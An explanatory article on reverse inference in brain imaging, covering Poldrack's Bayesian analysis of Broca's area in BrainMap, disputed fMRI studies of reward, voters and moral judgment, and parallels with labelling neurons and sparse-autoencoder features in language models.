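# Reverse inference in neuroscience and neural network interpretability

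## What reverse inference is in brain imaging and in neural networks

Reverse inference is common in cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains carry out mental processes such as memory and emotion. A researcher sees activity in one region of a person's brain, recalls that earlier studies linked the region to a certain process, and concludes that the process is under way. For example, they might see activity in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, and conclude that the person is anxious. Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, criticized the practice in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). Researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks reason in much the same way. They name a part of a network after the text that activates it, and when the part becomes active again, they treat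 the name as a description of what the network is doing.

### What a scanner records

Most of the brain evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the activity of neurons indirectly, through blood flow. When the neurons in a region become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there, and the scanner detects the change. This takes several seconds, whereas a neuron can fire hundreds of times per second, as Miller (2008) explains in *Growing Pains for fMRI*, a news feature in *Science*. The spatial resolution is also coarse, since the smallest unit of the image, a cube called a voxel, is a few millimetres on a side and contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or, by Miller's count, millions.

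A single scan cannot show which regions are "active", because every part of a living brain uses oxygen all the time. Researchers record the signal during two tasks and compare. *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (Poldrack and Wagner, 2004) describes an experiment of this kind by Otten and Rugg. In one task, people judged whether words named living things, and in the other they counted the syllables in words. The front part of the left inferior prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, gave more signal during the judgments about meaning, and the back part gave more during the counting. The coloured patches on a published brain image usually mark the voxels where such a difference passed a statistical threshold. "Active" therefore means more active than in the comparison task, and a region that is equally active in both does not appear on the map.

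### The three-step argument

A comparison like Otten and Rugg's goes from process to region: one task requires attention to meaning, so the researcher looks for where activity rises. This is forward inference. In the discussion sections of imaging papers, Poldrack found an "epidemic" of reasoning that goes the other way. It has three steps:

1. In this study, area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were presumably engaged in process X.
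3. So the activity of area Z in this study shows that task A engages process X.

The conclusion does not follow even if process X always activates area Z, the strongest form of step 2. Arguing "if X, then Z; Z; therefore X" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain always comes with clouds, but a cloudy sky does not prove rain. The argument needs the stronger premise that area Z is active if and only if process X is engaged, where "only if" rules out every other cause. Poldrack and Wagner had already conceded that few researchers would support such a claim about the prefrontal regions they were writing about.

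Step 2 is also uncertain, hence the word "presumably", because nobody observed process X in the earlier studies either. Their designers chose a task they believed required X, but tasks can differ in ways the designers did not consider.

Poldrack did not ask his colleagues to stop using reverse inference, and he counted his own papers among the many that use it to explain activity nobody had predicted. Although it is invalid as a deduction, it can be a sensible guess, and he allowed that such guesses might lead to discoveries. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction, which means moving from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. He used Bayes' theorem to show that the quality of the guess depends on how selectively the region responds and how likely the process was to begin with.

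### Reward in the striatum

In many papers the reverse inference is an aside. Poldrack picked out two in which the main conclusion depends on it. In both, the conclusion that something was rewarding was based on activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain.

In *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues asked why people will pay to punish a cheat when they gain nothing by it. Two anonymous players start with 10 money units each. Player A can send his 10 to player B, and the experimenter quadruples the sum. B, who now holds 50, either returns half or keeps everything. When B kept everything, A had a minute to choose a punishment while positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer, measured blood flow in his brain. A went through four such rounds. In three of them, B had chosen to keep the money. A could reduce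 B's earnings for free in one of these, reduce them at a cost to himself in another, and punish only symbolically in the third. In the remaining round, A could again pay to reduce B's earnings, but a random device had made B's choice for him. The caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum, was more active in the two rounds where B had chosen to keep the money and A could reduce his earnings. Earlier work had found the striatum active when people and monkeys received rewards, so the team concluded that people get satisfaction from punishing.

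Their case is stronger than the bare three steps. They had predicted activity in reward areas in advance, and they had evidence from behaviour. Eleven of the 14 men punished as hard as they could when it was free, and among those eleven, the men with more caudate activity in the free round also spent more when punishing cost money. The size of the free punishment cannot explain the difference in activity, since it was the same for all eleven. But pleasure is not the only possible explanation. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness*, a review of research on revenge and forgiveness, objects that activity in the striatum goes with the reinforcement of some behaviours over others and does not in itself imply enjoyment. A man with a strong drive to punish would also pay more to do it, whether he enjoyed it or not.

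The other study is Ferris, Kulkarni and colleagues' *Pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine* (2005), and the title states the inference. The team scanned rat mothers with fMRI while their pups suckled or while the mothers received cocaine. Suckling activated the brain's reward system. Cocaine also activated it in virgin females but lowered its activity in mothers. To conclude that suckling is "more rewarding", one has to assume that the signal measures reward and none of the many other differences between suckling and receiving cocaine. The Society for Neuroscience went further in a press release, *Maternal Nursing Instinct Found to Be More Biologically Rewarding Than Ingesting Cocaine* (2004), which announced that female rats prefer nursing "given the choice", at least while the pups are very young. The scans did not involve a choice, and when experimenters let rat mothers choose between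 a chamber they associate with cocaine and one they associate with pups, substantial numbers choose each on the tenth day after birth.

### Voters in the scanner

Reverse inference reached a much larger audience on 11 November 2007, when the *New York Times* printed *This Is Your Brain on Politics*, by Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues (2007). Some of them were academics and others worked for FKF Applied Research, which sold fMRI marketing studies. They had shown 20 swing voters photographs and videos of the candidates in the 2008 presidential election, and they reported the voters' feelings region by region. They took activity in the amygdala at the sight of Mitt Romney as a sign of anxiety, and activity in the insula, a fold in the brain's outer layer, as a sign of disgust in people who had rated John Edwards low.

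In places the article gave the scans more weight than voters' own answers. People who had rated Hillary Clinton unfavourably showed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which the article linked to being torn between two actions. It concluded that they seemed to be "battling unacknowledged impulses to like Mrs. Clinton". The article also interpreted the scans as showing a feeling of connection to the candidate Fred Thompson. It acknowledged that this feeling did not show up in the questionnaires, but took it as a hint that he might gain support later.

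Three days later the newspaper published a letter that Poldrack had drafted and 16 other cognitive neuroscientists had signed; he reproduces it in his slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*. The signatories argued that a brain region typically takes part in many mental states, so activity in one region can't show for certain whether a person is anxious. Arousal and positive emotions also activate the amygdala. Elizabeth Phelps of New York University, one of the signatories, told Miller in an interview that intense smells and sexually arousing images do too. The signatories also objected that the study had apparently not been peer reviewed and that the article gave too little detail for anyone to judge it.

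Martha Farah, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was more sympathetic. She saw no reason to suspect careless image processing and thought the scans might hold some real information about the voters. Her doubts, in a guest post on the article (2007), were about how the team had interpreted the scans. Insula activity might mean disgust, but it might also mean thoughts of pain or a sense of unfairness. The team had also divided the data by sex, by opinion of the candidate, by time in the scanner and by photograph or video, which made it hard not to find some interpretable pattern. She proposed that the team test its method by scanning people whose attitudes to the person on the screen everyone could agree on beforehand, then interpreting the scans without knowing who had been looking at whom. Poldrack suggested to Miller a similar test, which was to record the pattern of activity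 that spiders, snakes and hypodermic needles evoke and see whether the pattern for Romney matches it.

Marco Iacoboni, a UCLA neuroscientist and co-author of the newspaper article, defended it, saying that most of his critics draw reverse inferences themselves. Poldrack agreed and gave the example of a widely cited 2001 study, in which Greene and colleagues inferred emotion in moral judgment from regions that other studies had connected to memory and language. The 2001 study had stronger evidence, though. Poldrack noted that Greene's team also had response times, which pointed to emotional conflict in the same dilemmas as the scans did. Iacoboni and his co-authors had questionnaires, but the answers about Thompson didn't support what they inferred from the scans.

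### Activations, features and labels

A large language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then recalculates these numbers using the surrounding text. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "bat", whose numbers may lose their animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. The numbers the layers compute for a given text are the model's activations. They change with every input, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. The higher that number, the more the neuron affects later layers.

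To find out what a neuron does, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the neuron most, and label it with what those passages have in common. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write labels for the neurons of the smaller model GPT-2, such as "this neuron activates for military related words". Keller and Eisenmann report that the labels matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well, with a correlation of at least 0.8, but not that of the vast majority. Part of the reason is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

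Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get round this. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that takes the activations at one point in a model and rewrites them as a sum of a few items from a very long list. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder looks for

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each f is a number that says how much of that direction the current input contains. Training favours a close match to x and penalises the use of many directions at once, so that for any one input nearly all the f's are zero. Each direction is called a feature, and the feature is active when its f is above zero. One feature usually spreads over many neurons, and one neuron can take part in many features.

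Features are given meanings after training, in the same way as neurons. A person or a language model reads the passages on which f is highest and writes a short phrase describing what the feature represents. Keller and Eisenmann define a feature as a pattern that corresponds to a single concept humans can understand. This definition assumes the hoped-for result, and they concede that not all features are interpretable. Here, "component" means a neuron, a feature or any other part of a network whose activity researchers measure.

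### Giving a region a role and reading a process from it

Role assignment means inferring the function of a region or component from the tasks or inputs that activate it. Reverse inference means concluding that a process is engaged on a particular occasion because the region or component with that function is active then. The two are easy to confuse because the same author often makes both inferences within a few pages.

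Poldrack and Wagner do so openly. Drawing on many comparisons like Otten and Rugg's, they assigned roles to two parts of the left inferior prefrontal cortex, arguing that the front part processes meaning and the back part speech sounds. They then took up an old dispute over whether repeating words to oneself, without thinking about their meaning, is enough to create a memory. Davachi, Maril and Wagner had found that activity in the back part during rote repetition predicted which words people later remembered. Poldrack and Wagner concluded that processing speech sounds contributes to new memories. This is a reverse inference, and a fairly safe one, because silent repetition very probably involves speech sounds anyway. But the scanner recorded only activity in that part of the brain, and the link to speech sounds came from the role that earlier studies had given it.

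The network example concerns Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers labelled its features by hand, grouped related ones, and drew a graph of how the active features feed into one another on a given prompt. The prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. According to Keller and Eisenmann, the graph shows the model working in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Labelling some features "Texas" is a role assignment. Concluding that the model arrived at Texas on this prompt because those features were active is a reverse inference. This inference has more support than one from a brain scan would, since the graph also traces which features drive which, but it still depends on the label being right.

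If researchers are wrong about what a brain region does, every inference that relies on that role carries the same mistake. One region became associated with recognising places because it responds to pictures of them. Roger Tootell of Harvard told Miller in 2008 that his group's newer scans suggested the neurons there prefer edges, and that he planned recordings in monkeys to find out more. If those neurons do prefer edges, researchers were wrong to treat activity there as a sign that a person was recognising a place, however well they designed their studies. The prefrontal roles are open to the same kind of doubt. Gold and Buckner found the "meaning" region active while people judged the vowels of made-up words, and proposed that it handles controlled processing of any kind. Poldrack and Wagner were not persuaded, because real words had produced more than twice as much activity, but they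 left the question open.

Reverse inference can also fail when the role is right. The amygdala does respond to anxiety, but the Romney claim was unsound because the amygdala responds to other things too. Role assignment and reverse inference both fail here because the researcher has left out what else produces the activity. Suppose that the 20 passages on which a neuron is most active all concern armies, but that the neuron also responds, a little less strongly, to chess commentary. A researcher who reads only those 20 passages will label it "military". Anyone who then sees it active on a new text and concludes that the model is dealing with war will be wrong about every chess report. Looking more closely at the neuron's activation on that text will not reveal the mistake, because the label was written without the chess examples.

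### Where the two cases differ

Researchers can find out what else produces an activity pattern far more easily in a network than in a brain. People in a scanner have to keep their heads still for long periods, which rules out most of what people do. A network can process any text a researcher supplies, including millions of passages and ones written to show that a label is wrong. Researchers can also record an exact value for every neuron at every token, whereas fMRI gives a delayed average over a cube of tissue.

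Researchers can also change any part of a network. For example, they can set one neuron to zero, run the same text again and see what happens to the output, with everything else the same. The nearest equivalent in a healthy person is transcranial magnetic stimulation, which briefly disturbs a patch of the brain with magnetic fields. When Devlin and colleagues used it on the left inferior prefrontal cortex, people's judgments about meaning became slower but no less accurate. From this, Poldrack and Wagner could conclude only that the region is needed for normal access to meaning, and perhaps not for access itself.

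Neuroscientists have better-tested terms for mental processes than researchers who study language models. Psychology's list of these processes is disputed, and Poldrack complained that the versions in imaging databases were too coarse, but a term such as "phonological processing" has been studied in decades of behavioural experiments. Researchers have no agreed list for language models. A feature's label is whatever phrase its reader came up with, and no body of experiments settles whether "military words" names a process, a topic or a habit of the training text. Using terms from human psychology does not settle such questions either. Keller and Eisenmann describe a dispute over theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. Ullman showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 often passed a standard test, in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but failed when the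 bag was transparent. He doubted that the model had a theory of mind. Pi and colleagues instead traced many such failures to the model not working out that a person can see into a transparent bag. It did better when the prompt spelled this out.

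## How much an activation shows: Poldrack's Bayesian analysis

An activation can make a mental process more probable, even though reverse inference fails as a deduction. Poldrack estimated that activity in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe traditionally associated with language, roughly doubles the odds that a person is processing language.

### Bayes' theorem

Imaging studies estimate how often a region is active when a process is under way, but a reverse inference depends on how probable the process is when the region is active. These probabilities can differ greatly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), about 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8% of Americans of that age died that year.

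Bayes' theorem converts one kind into the other. Let X stand for "the process is under way" and Z for "the region is active". The vertical bar means "given". Poldrack used this form:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) × P(X) / [P(Z | X) × P(X) + P(Z | not X) × P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability of the process before the researcher sees the activity. P(Z | X) is the region's sensitivity, the share of cases with the process in which the region is active. P(Z | not X) is the share of cases without the process in which the region is active. The denominator adds the probability that the process is present and the region is active to the probability that the process is absent and the region is active, which gives the activation base rate, P(Z). The left side is the posterior, the probability of the process once the researcher has seen the activity.

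Poldrack's example is the weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, the sky is cloudy on 30% of days, and rain never falls without clouds. On a cloudy day the probability of rain is then 1.0 × 0.2 / 0.3, or 0.67. (His paper prints the 1.0 and the 0.67 with their labels swapped, but the arithmetic is right.)

The theorem is easier to use with odds, which are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite:

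posterior odds = prior odds × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. In the weather example, the prior odds of rain are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Dry days make up 80% of all days and cloudy dry days 10%, so one dry day in eight is cloudy. Every rainy day is cloudy, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/8, or 8. The odds of rain on a cloudy day are therefore 8 × 1/4, or 2 to 1, which matches the earlier probability of 0.67.

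This form separates what the researcher believed beforehand (the prior odds) from the evidence the activity adds (the likelihood ratio). Two people who disagree about whether a task makes anyone anxious can still agree on how strongly amygdala activity suggests anxiety.

When the choice is between X and not X, the likelihood ratio equals the Bayes factor, which is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds. The statistician Harold Jeffreys introduced the Bayes factor in the 1930s. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes his number as the posterior odds when the prior probability is one half, which is equivalent because the prior odds are then 1. Poldrack uses cut-offs that he credits to Jeffreys, in which a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong. These cut-offs are conventions, much like the 0.05 threshold in significance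 testing.

### Broca's area in the BrainMap database

Poldrack took his rates from BrainMap, a database of published imaging results. For each experimental comparison, BrainMap stores the coordinates of the peaks of activity and a code for the kind of mental function studied. In September 2005 it held 3,222 comparisons from 749 papers.

He chose a point in the left inferior frontal gyrus that McDermott and colleagues had found active when people attended to either the sounds or the meanings of words. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around this point. He then counted the comparisons that had reported activity inside the cube, separating those that BrainMap had coded as language from the rest.

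| | Active | Not active | Total | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 | 869 | 0.191 |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 | 0.085 |
| All comparisons | 365 | 2,857 | 3,222 | 0.113 |

The first two shares are the rates used in Bayes' theorem. The cube was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 0.191 / 0.085, or about 2.3. This is weak evidence by Jeffreys's convention.

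Language tasks activated the cube 166 times and other kinds of task activated it 199 times, so 45% of the 365 activations came from language comparisons. This share is the region's precision for language. It is also the posterior for someone whose prior is 27%, the proportion of language comparisons in the database.

The ratio of 2.3 is an estimate. If the 3,222 comparisons were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.9 to 2.7. But each paper contributed more than four comparisons on average, often using the same volunteers, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, the ratio is very unlikely to be 1. With thousands of comparisons, a researcher can be nearly certain that a region is active more often during language tasks and still learn little from seeing it active once.

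### What the prior does to the answer

Poldrack illustrated the result with a prior of 0.5. The prior odds are then 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 2.3 to 1, and the posterior is 0.69. But researchers usually use reverse inference when the task was not designed to involve the process, and in those cases, he wrote, the prior will be relatively low.

With a prior of 0.2, the prior odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 2.26, the likelihood ratio before rounding, gives posterior odds of 0.56, or a probability of 0.36. With a prior of 0.05, the same steps give a probability of 0.11. In both cases the person is probably not processing language, even though "Broca's area" is active.

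| Prior | Posterior if the region is active | Posterior if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Costa, Manuello and colleagues (2021), in *BACON*, describe the debate that followed Poldrack's paper as centred mainly on the choice of prior. Their software automates his calculation for every point in the brain, using one set of BrainMap studies on a topic and another on everything else. It always starts from even odds, so its posterior is the Bayes factor divided by one plus the Bayes factor. They argue that it is natural to treat the priors as equal when nothing is known about them.

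Cao and Reimann (2020), in *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, call the same assumption, a prior of 0.5, arbitrary when it is used in the online database Neurosynth. In their view, a posterior of 0.7 computed this way is meaningful only when compared with 0.5 or with the posteriors for other processes at the same location. They have the better argument. BrainMap now sorts experiments into more than 50 categories, and a prior of 0.5 for each would imply that an average comparison involves at least 25 of them. That is hard to believe, because researchers design these comparisons to isolate one process.

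Even priors also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. When Costa and colleagues tested their tool on pain, they kept points with a posterior of at least 0.7, and then of at least 0.8 to look at the more specific ones. With even priors, 0.7 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 2.3, the same as Poldrack's weak result for language, and 0.8 corresponds to 4. *Selectivity of timing*, a 2023 analysis that used the tool to look for regions specific to judging time, outlined the areas with a posterior of 0.4 or more. By the tool's formula, 0.4 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 0.67, so activity at the edges of those areas would make it slightly less probable that a person is judging time.

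### When the region is not active

In Poldrack's counts, an inactive Broca's area is very weak evidence against language, though a researcher might expect it to be strong. The cube was inactive in 703 of 869 language comparisons (0.809) and in 2,154 of 2,353 others (0.915). Dividing the first proportion by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.88, which would lower a prior probability of language from 0.5 to 0.47.

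The cause is the region's low sensitivity. About four in five language comparisons reported no activity in the cube, so inactivity there is only weak evidence against language involvement. Even if no other kind of task ever activated the cube, inactivity would have a likelihood ratio of 0.81, while activity would prove that language was involved. Activity and inactivity can therefore provide evidence of very different strengths, and a researcher has to work out each one separately.

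Part of the low sensitivity comes from how imaging works, since language areas may not show up as active when both tasks in a comparison use language. Small samples also miss real effects. In BrainMap, "not active" means only that no peak inside the cube passed the study's statistical threshold, so the tissue may still have been active.

### Two measures of selectivity

Poldrack called the selectivity of the region the greatest determinant of how strong a reverse inference is. He described selectivity as the region's rate of activation when the process is engaged divided by its rate of activation across all tasks. For Broca's area, this is 0.191 / 0.113, or about 1.7. But he calculated a different quantity, a Bayes factor of 2.3, which divides by the rate of activation when the process is not engaged.

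Both numbers are legitimate, but they have different uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry uses the term "probability ratio" for the one that divides by the overall rate. Multiplying the prior probability by this ratio gives the posterior probability, while multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds.

The probability ratio is awkward to use because the overall rate of activation depends on how common the process is. The ratio is 1.7 only when 27% of cases involve language, as in BrainMap. With a prior of 0.5, the overall rate is midway between 0.191 and 0.085, and the ratio falls to 1.4. Multiplying 1.7 by that prior would give 0.84 instead of the correct 0.69, and multiplying it by a prior of 0.6 would give a probability greater than 1. The likelihood ratio is 2.3 whatever the prior, so "selectivity" here means the likelihood ratio.

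Studies that use BrainMap often rely on the other comparison. *Multi-Modal Imaging of Neural Correlates of Motor Speed Performance*, for example, characterized a region by the categories of task in which it was active significantly more often than across the whole database. This is a sound way to test whether a region prefers a category, because whenever one of the two ratios is above 1, the other is too. It does not show how strong the preference is, and a statistically significant preference can be as modest as the one for language in Broca's area.

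A high specificity can also be misleading. In medical testing, specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Poldrack's cube has a specificity for language of 91.5%, but its sensitivity is only 19.1%. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity, which here is a little over 2, so the evidence is weak.

### The size of the region

The result also depends on how large a region the researcher considers. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of four sizes around the same point.

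| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 |

A larger cube includes neighbouring tissue that does other things, so more comparisons of every kind have a peak somewhere inside it. A cube that enclosed the whole brain would be active in nearly every comparison, and its Bayes factor would be close to 1. Poldrack concluded that reverse inference is most informative when researchers use small regions.

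Only the smallest cube, at 4 mm, reached moderate evidence, and its Bayes factor could easily be too high or too low because it is based on so few activations. Poldrack did not publish the counts, but this cube has 1/125 of the volume of the 20 mm cube, so only about three of the 365 activations would fall inside it if activity were spread evenly. The real number was probably higher, since the centre came from a study of language. The reported position of a peak is also uncertain, so Costa and colleagues treat each peak as a cloud of possible positions, with a width adjusted to the number of people in the study.

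Researchers often use regions much larger than any of the cubes that had the higher Bayes factors. Poldrack noted that they commonly equate Broca's area with the pars triangularis, a section of the left inferior frontal gyrus. This section has a volume of 20,104 cubic millimetres in a standard brain atlas, which he estimated to be about the size of a 28 mm cube. A cube of that size should have a Bayes factor between 1.7 and 2.3.

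The name of a region can also be ambiguous. In many regions, the folds on the brain's surface are a poor guide to the microscopic borders where the types and layers of cells change (Devlin and Poldrack, 2007). Two papers that both report activity in "Broca's area" may therefore be describing different tissue.

### From task to process to activity

Poldrack also drew the reasoning as a graph with three levels. The tasks that the experimenter sets are at the top, unobservable mental processes are in the middle, and measurements of brain activity and behaviour, such as response times, are at the bottom. An arrow from a task to a process stands for the probability that the task engages that process, and an arrow from a process to a measurement stands for the probability that the process produces it. Forward inference follows the arrows down, while reverse inference starts from a measurement and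 goes back up.

The prior in the graph, P(X) in the theorem, is the probability of the process given the task. Poldrack left the task out of the formula only to keep it short. Suppose that the prior probability of anxiety is 0.5 for someone waiting for an electric shock and 0.05 for someone looking at a photograph of a politician, and that an active amygdala has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 for anxiety. The same amygdala activity would then give a posterior probability of 0.70 for the first person and 0.11 for the second. A researcher who ignored the task and relied on the amygdala's association with anxiety would interpret the activity the same way in both people.

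The strength of a reverse inference depends on how much more likely the activation is when the mental process is engaged than when it isn't. If the activation never occurs without the process, the inference is deductively valid. In Poldrack's counts, even Broca's area, one of the brain's best-known specialized regions, doesn't meet this condition, since tasks coded as something other than language activated it 199 times.

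Behaviour, like brain activity, is an observable result of mental processes, so inferences from it are open to the same objection. A psychologist who sees a slow response and infers mental conflict is also reasoning backwards, since people respond slowly for many reasons, such as tiredness, difficulty or a badly worded question. Poldrack made this point in a single sentence, but it means his criticism does not treat brain scans as worse evidence than behaviour. Any inference from an observable result to a hidden process depends on the same two quantities, and for brain regions at least, researchers can estimate one of them from databases.

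### Two ways to strengthen an inference

Under Bayes' theorem, a researcher can improve a reverse inference by finding a more selective measurement or by raising the prior.

Experimenters have little control over selectivity, since they cannot change what a region responds to. Poldrack advised them to at least estimate it, to use small regions, and to consider whether several regions together are more selective than one. Suppose two regions each had a likelihood ratio of 2.3 for language, and their activity was independent given whether language was involved. If both were active, the combined ratio would be about 5. But regions in the same network tend to be active together whatever the cause, so the second region would usually add less evidence.

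The prior is easier to influence, because an experimenter can choose a task that is very likely to engage the process. Poldrack pointed out that this helps studies designed from the start to draw a particular reverse inference more than it helps authors trying to explain an unexpected activation afterwards. But when the prior is high, the scan adds little. If the task already makes language 90% likely, activity in his cube raises the probability only to 95%. The conclusion is safer, but nearly all of its support comes from the task.

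Behavioural evidence can also raise the prior. Poldrack's example was response times in Greene and colleagues' study of moral judgment. For "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, people took longer to answer when they judged the act appropriate than when they judged it inappropriate. For impersonal dilemmas, the pattern was reversed. Greene's team took the slow approvals as a sign that people were working against an emotional reaction.

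If such evidence raised the prior for emotion from 0.2 to 0.4, an activation with a likelihood ratio of 2.3 would give a posterior of 0.60 instead of 0.36. But this holds only if the two kinds of evidence are independent. If some dilemmas are harder, the difficulty could slow people down and increase activity in the same regions, and the response times would then add less evidence than they seem to. Poldrack wrote that the combination is stronger to the degree that the claims about behaviour are plausible.

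### Limits of the database

Poldrack presented the BrainMap analysis as a proof of concept and named two weaknesses. He considered the more important one to be that the database describes experiments in very broad terms. In 2005 its categories for cognition included attention, memory, reasoning and language, and it divided language only into orthography, phonology, semantics, speech and syntax. So his result for "language" as a whole cannot show whether the left inferior prefrontal cortex separates sound from meaning, as he and Wagner had argued it does.

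Broad categories can also distort the likelihood ratio. BrainMap's codes reflect what an experiment was about, which may differ from participants' mental processes. For instance, people in a memory experiment may silently repeat the words they have to remember, but the experiment could still be coded as "not language". Suppose this was true of one in five of the 2,353 other comparisons, and those activated the cube as often as the language comparisons did. The activation rate for the remaining comparisons would then be about 5.8%, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 2.3 to 3.3, from weak evidence to moderate. Poldrack thought powerful reverse inferences would require a detailed, agreed list of mental processes, or cognitive ontology.

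BrainMap has since grown about tenfold. *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response* (2024), a study of decision-making, used 7,937 of its imaging studies, all of healthy adults. More studies make the estimated rates more precise, but they do not correct errors in how the database classifies experiments.

The other weakness is that the database is not a representative sample of what people do with their brains. It holds only the experiments that researchers chose to run, journals published and BrainMap's staff entered. Poldrack listed the effect of this selection on estimates of selectivity as a question for future research. The effect could be large. If BrainMap had included 500 more comparisons on some popular topic unrelated to language, and half of them had activated the cube, the rate for "not language" would have risen from 8.5% to 15.7% and the likelihood ratio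 would have fallen to 1.2. Activation in Broca's area would then have seemed to be almost no evidence of language, even though nothing about the brain had changed.

The same issue arises wherever researchers have to decide what counts as "not X". *Identification of a diagnosis-selective neurobiological substrate*, published in 2026, uses Costa and colleagues' tool to look for differences in brain structure that are specific to bipolar disorder, major depression or schizophrenia. For schizophrenia, the comparison set combines data on the other two disorders with psychiatric data from BrainMap. A high posterior therefore means that a difference is more typical of schizophrenia than of other psychiatric conditions, but it does not show whether the same difference is common in stroke or dementia.

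## Defences of reverse inference: rival hypotheses, fixed tasks and the search for hypotheses

Poldrack's calculation needs the prior and the rate at which a region is active when the process is absent, and researchers seldom have either number. Some defenders of reverse inference propose doing without them by comparing the process with one named rival, staying within a single task, or making weaker claims. A fourth proposal replaces reverse inference with a different kind of argument. All four bear on the 2001 study of moral judgment by Greene and colleagues, which researchers still dispute.

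### Why people refuse to push

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" dilemma, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the "footbridge" dilemma, you can save the five only by throwing a large person off a bridge into its path. Most people say you should divert the trolley but not throw the person, although one person dies instead of five either way.

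*There and Up Again* (Del Pinal and Nathan, 2013) sets out two explanations. According to the rule theory, people normally follow a rule to save the greater number, but a second rule against using a person directly as a means blocks the first. According to the emotion theory, the thought of using someone in this way causes fear, distress or disgust, which blocks the first rule.

Greene's team scanned people while they considered many such dilemmas, sorted into "personal" ones like the footbridge and "impersonal" ones like the switch. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) list the results in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*. The medial prefrontal cortex, posterior cingulate cortex and angular gyrus, which researchers at the time linked to emotion, were more active for personal dilemmas. Parts of the middle frontal gyrus and parietal lobe, which they linked to working memory, were more active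 for impersonal ones. Del Pinal and Nathan also list the amygdala and build their main example on it, but Quinlan and Cohen do not list it.

Concluding from activity in these areas that personal dilemmas engage emotion is a reverse inference. Del Pinal and Nathan think the inference is good and favours the emotion theory.

### Comparing two named processes

The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2014 that activity can be evidence between two candidate processes even when it is poor evidence for either one alone. His argument has this form:

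1. An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first.
2. Activity in area Z is more probable when process X is engaged than when process Y is engaged.
3. So activity in area Z is evidence for X over Y.

Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, describe Machery's likelihood ratio as a way to avoid choosing priors. The "not X" rate in Poldrack's ratio is an average over every other process, weighted by how common each one is, so it changes with the mix of experiments in the database. Machery's ratio avoids this problem because it compares X with a single process, Y. A region that responds to X and 19 other processes can still separate X from Y very well, provided Y is not one of the 19.

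Comparing two rival hypotheses does not show whether either is probable. Suppose the amygdala is active in 60% of cases of fear, 10% of cases of following a rule and 80% of cases of meeting something new. Activity then favours fear over rule-following by 6 to 1. Suppose also that exactly one of the three is under way, with prior probabilities of 0.1 for fear, 0.1 for rule-following and 0.8 for novelty. Activity in the amygdala then lowers the probability of fear from 0.10 to 0.08. The 6 to 1 comparison is still correct, but a researcher who considered only fear and rule-following would become more confident of fear when the evidence counted against it.

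Premise 1 is the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking set out in 1965 under the name "logic of support". The Error Statistics blog post *Breaking the Law! (of likelihood)* (2014) objects that anyone who keeps searching can easily find a rival that fits the data better. After seeing an active amygdala, for instance, a researcher could invent a process that always activates the amygdala in exactly this experiment, and by the law of likelihood the evidence would favour it over fear. The natural reply is to require researchers to take the rivals from existing theories and name them before the scan. That rules out such inventions, but it cannot ensure that the true process is on the list.

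The rule and emotion theories suit Machery's method, since psychologists had defended versions of both. Del Pinal and Nathan compare them in two steps, first inferring emotion from the brain area and then the theory from emotion. Emotion is certain to occur in the footbridge dilemma if the emotion theory is true, whereas it may or may not occur, as a side effect, if the rule theory is true. So evidence of emotion always favours the emotion theory.

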